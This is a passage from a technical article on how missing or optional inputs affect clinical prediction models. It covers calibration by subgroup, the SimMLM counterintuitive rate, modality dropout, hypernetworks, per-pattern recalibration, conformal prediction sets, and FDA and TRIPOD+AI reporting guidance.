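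On a third collection, from patients with multiple myeloma, removing sex lowered performance by 0.029, but removing both sex and age lowered it by only 0.019. The model therefore did better with neither field than with age alone. The differences are small and may be due to chance, and the hospitals also coded diagnoses differently. Still, a developer who looked only at the internal test would have concluded that clinics could leave both fields blank.

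Studies of how a missing field affects calibration in particular groups seem to be rare, but a simple example shows the problem. Suppose that 80-year-olds have a risk of 25% and 40-year-olds a risk of 5%, that there are equally many of each, and that nothing else in the record reveals a patient's age. If age is missing, the best prediction is 15% for everyone. This is perfectly calibrated across all patients with no recorded age, but it is 10 percentage points too low for the 80-year-olds and 10 points too high for the 40-year-olds. With an alarm threshold of 20%, the model would not flag any of the 80-year-olds.

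### When fewer inputs give a better answer

The myeloma result is an example of a less obvious failure, in which a model does better with fewer inputs. *SimMLM* (Li, Chen and Han, 2025) introduced the counterintuitive rate to measure how often this happens. For a patient with four MRI scans, there are 15 possible selections of one or more scans, and 50 pairs in which one selection contains the other. The rate is the share of these pairs in which the model scores higher with the smaller selection, averaged over patients.

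Researchers measured the effect of absent inputs on networks that outline brain tumours, using 66 test patients. They graded each outline by its Dice score, which is twice the volume it shares with the expert's outline divided by the sum of the two volumes.

| Part of the tumour | Competing method (MoMKE) | SimMLM without its special loss | SimMLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing tumour | 14.6% | 10.5% | 7.2% |
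| Tumour core | 32.5% | 30.9% | 28.2% |
| Whole tumour | 9.9% | 3.9% | 3.8% |

For the tumour core, an additional scan made the outline worse in more than a quarter of the comparisons, even with the best method. One reason is that some scans are much more informative than others. For enhancing tumour, SimMLM's average Dice score was 80.4 with all four scans, 78.6 with only the scan taken after an injection of contrast agent, and 55.8 with only the other three. Once the contrast scan is available, the rest add little information, so they are about as likely to worsen a given patient's outline as to improve it.

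Even a model that uses a test result perfectly can give some patients a worse prediction than it would without the result. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients who all had a test, 86 healthy patients tested positive. The best possible predictor gives them a risk of 57%, compared with 14% without the result. Another 28 patients were ill but tested negative, and their predicted risk drops from 14% to 3.5%. The test therefore makes the prediction worse for 114 of the 1,000 patients, so the ideal rate in this example is 11.4%.

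Averages over many patients are a safer check, because an extra input cannot increase the expected loss of the best possible predictor. If a model's average loss is clearly higher with the input than without it, the model has a problem such as overfitting or unstable training. In *MuteBench*, ShaSpec's AUROC on one intensive-care data set rose from 0.610 to 0.645 when 20% of the channels were missing, and several runs on that data set had collapsed during training.

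### Training the model for missing inputs

Modality dropout is the simplest remedy for missing inputs. Its main drawback is some loss of accuracy on complete records, since one set of weights has to serve every combination of inputs. *No Modality Left Behind* (Fürböck, Weiser and colleagues, 2025) measured this loss when sorting brain tumour patients into short, medium and long survival. When all 177 training patients had four MRI scans, balanced accuracy was 0.49 with ordinary training and 0.45 with modality dropout. When only a quarter of them had all four, ordinary training could use only that quarter and reached 0.38, while modality dropout reached 0.44.

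Fürböck and colleagues' own remedy is a hypernetwork, a network that produces the weights of another network. It receives a list of which scans are present, such as "yes, no, yes, yes", and outputs a complete classifier for that combination. This is similar to fitting a separate model for each pattern, except that all the patterns share what the hypernetwork learns. It reached 0.49 when the training data were complete and 0.46 when a quarter of them were, so it avoided the loss of performance seen with modality dropout. However, training was unstable when the combination changed at every step, so they kept each combination for ten steps.

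The evidence that the hypernetwork outperforms modality dropout is weak. Each model was trained 30 times but always tested on the same 36 patients. One more correct prediction raises balanced accuracy by 0.02 to 0.04, so the hypernetwork's lead amounts to about one more patient classified correctly.

SimMLM adds a penalty for doing worse with more inputs. Each scan has its own network, and a small additional network decides how much weight each one's output gets. Missing scans get a weight of zero. In each training step, the method draws two selections of scans from the same patient, one contained in the other, and minimizes

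L(more) + L(fewer) + λ max(0, L(more) − L(fewer)),

where L is the ordinary loss and λ = 0.1. The last term is zero unless the larger selection has the higher loss. Adding it raised the average Dice score by about one point for each part of the tumour and slightly reduced the calibration error. It requires two predictions per patient in each step, which is a modest cost.

The penalty can also distort predicted probabilities, because it applies even to predictions that were reasonable given the test result but turned out wrong. In the example of 1,000 tested patients, it applies to the 86 healthy patients who tested positive, so their labels count 1 + λ times. With λ = 0.1, the model learns a risk of 112/(112 + 86 × 1.1) ≈ 54% after a positive test instead of 57%. With λ = 1, it learns 39%. Li and colleagues saw no such harm in outlining tumours, but developers who use this loss to predict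 risks should keep λ small and check calibration.

### Separate corrections for each input pattern

If developers hide inputs at random during training, none of these methods corrects for doctors' choices about whom to test. Recalibrating the predictions separately for each pattern of missing inputs can correct for those choices. At the hospital in the earlier example, recalibrating all the patients together would hardly help, because the average prediction was already close to the true average.

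Half of the tested patients at the hospital were ill, compared with 14% in development, so their odds of illness were 6.1 times as high. Multiplying the predicted odds of all tested patients by 6.1 raises predicted risks of 57% and 3.5% to 89% and 18%. Multiplying the odds of the untested patients by 0.32 lowers their predicted risk from 14% to 5%. These two multipliers, both estimated from the hospital's own outcomes, correct all three risks and raise the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.83.

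The corrections require a lot of data. If a pattern occurs in 2% of patients, collecting 100 examples of it takes about 5,000 patients. The corrections also become wrong when test-ordering habits change, as do the predictions of a model with a missingness indicator.

Separate alarm thresholds are a weaker solution than recalibration. Suppose the hospital sets each group's threshold to find 90% of the ill patients in that group. All untested patients have the same predicted risk, so finding 90% of the 40 ill ones requires an alarm for all 800. With recalibrated risks, the hospital can use a single threshold of 10%, which raises an alarm for the 200 tested patients and finds 100 of the 140 who are ill.

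### Prediction sets with a guarantee

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right answer. Developers take calibration cases that the model did not train on and score each one, for example by one minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. For a 90% guarantee with 100 calibration cases, the threshold is the 91st smallest score. The set for a new case contains every answer that scores at or below the threshold. The guarantee holds for any model, as long as new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases.

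Missing inputs break this condition if the calibration cases were complete. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (Moayedikia, 2026) therefore computes a separate threshold for each combination of inputs. The table shows how often the prediction sets contained the right answer on three non-medical benchmarks when the target was 90%.

| Task | One threshold, all inputs | One threshold, some missing | Separate thresholds, all inputs | Separate thresholds, some missing |
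|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits from image and sound | 89.3% | 66.7% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Sentiment of a speaker | 87.9% | 94.3% | 88.6% | 89.6% |
| Humour in talks | 90.2% | 95.1% | 90.7% | 90.1% |

The first row probably overstates the benefit of separate thresholds. With one threshold, the prediction sets contained the right digit in 74% of all test cases. A threshold calibrated on the same mix of complete and incomplete cases as the test set would have reached about 90%, so the calibration cases were probably more complete than the test cases. Calibrating on a realistic mix could correct much of this shortfall, but coverage for individual patterns of missing inputs could still be too high or too low.

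Reliable sets can be too large to be useful. For the digits, the sets contained an average of 5.65 of the ten possible answers with separate thresholds and 1.79 with one threshold. Moayedikia also estimates that each pattern needs about 100 calibration cases for a stable threshold. Even then, the true coverage for a pattern typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points, because the threshold depends on which 100 cases the developers used.

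In the hospital example, suppose the model predicts the correct risks of 89% after a positive test, 18% after a negative test and 5% without a test. With one threshold for all 1,000 patients, the prediction set is "ill" after a positive test and "not ill" for everyone else. These sets contain the right answer for 95% of untested patients but only 85% of tested ones. With separate thresholds for tested and untested patients, the set after a negative test becomes "ill or not ill", and coverage among tested patients rises to 95%. The 110 patients with a negative test then get no definite answer, which is reasonable because their doctors were worried enough to order the test.

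For the untested patients, however, the guarantee is almost useless, because answering "not ill" for all of them is right 95% of the time but misses all 40 who are ill. For a rare disease, developers would also need separate thresholds for ill and healthy patients, which requires about 100 ill calibration patients for each pattern.

### Comparison with a student that never takes the input

A student that never takes x* as input needs none of these remedies, but it gives up the information in x* for the patients who have it. Because Brier scores are averages over patients, the scores from the intensive-care study can be used to estimate this loss roughly. If 80% of patients have notes and the notes are missing at random, the combined system has a Brier score of 0.8 × 0.067 + 0.2 × 0.075 ≈ 0.069, compared with 0.075 for a model that never uses notes. A student trained with notes would have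 to make up that difference from vital signs alone. If only 10% of patients have notes, the combined system scores 0.074, a gain that hardly justifies validating and monitoring a second input.

Developers can combine approaches by using one model for patients who have x* and a fallback for those who don't, with the fallback being a student trained with x* as privileged information. Bakumenko and colleagues' design would allow this because it trains the two networks separately, so changing the fallback need not reduce accuracy on complete records.

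### What the FDA and TRIPOD+AI ask for

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit when they seek authorization for a medical device that uses AI. It recommends describing all the device's inputs, including whether users enter them by hand or the device receives them automatically. If users can configure the device, manufacturers should list what users can change, such as software inputs and alert thresholds. The description should also cover who makes these choices, whether they apply to a patient, a clinic or a whole hospital network, how users can tell which settings are in use, and how the settings might affect decisions.

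An age field that a clinic can switch off would fall under these recommendations. The draft also advises manufacturers to evaluate performance across subgroups of the intended patients. It defines bias as systematic error, which can affect only some patients, depending for example on age, sex or input device. Patients without an optional input are a natural subgroup to add. The guidance is not binding, and an FDA agenda of planned documents puts the final version on its B-list, the lower of two priority levels.

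TRIPOD+AI lists 27 items that researchers should report when they develop or evaluate a clinical prediction model. The *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* (2024) includes the number of missing values for each input, how they were handled and any assumptions about why they are missing. Researchers who fill in missing values should confirm that they did so separately for training and test data. They should also report calibration as well as ranking, explain how they chose any alarm threshold, and describe any recalibration, including for particular groups or settings. Inputs should be measured no later than the moment the model is meant to run.

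Item 27a of the *TRIPOD+AI Checklist* asks developers to describe how to handle poor-quality or unavailable input data when the model is used. For a model with an optional input, a useful answer would report the number of patients and outcomes and the calibration for each pattern of available inputs, and identify the pattern for which the model should give no prediction.
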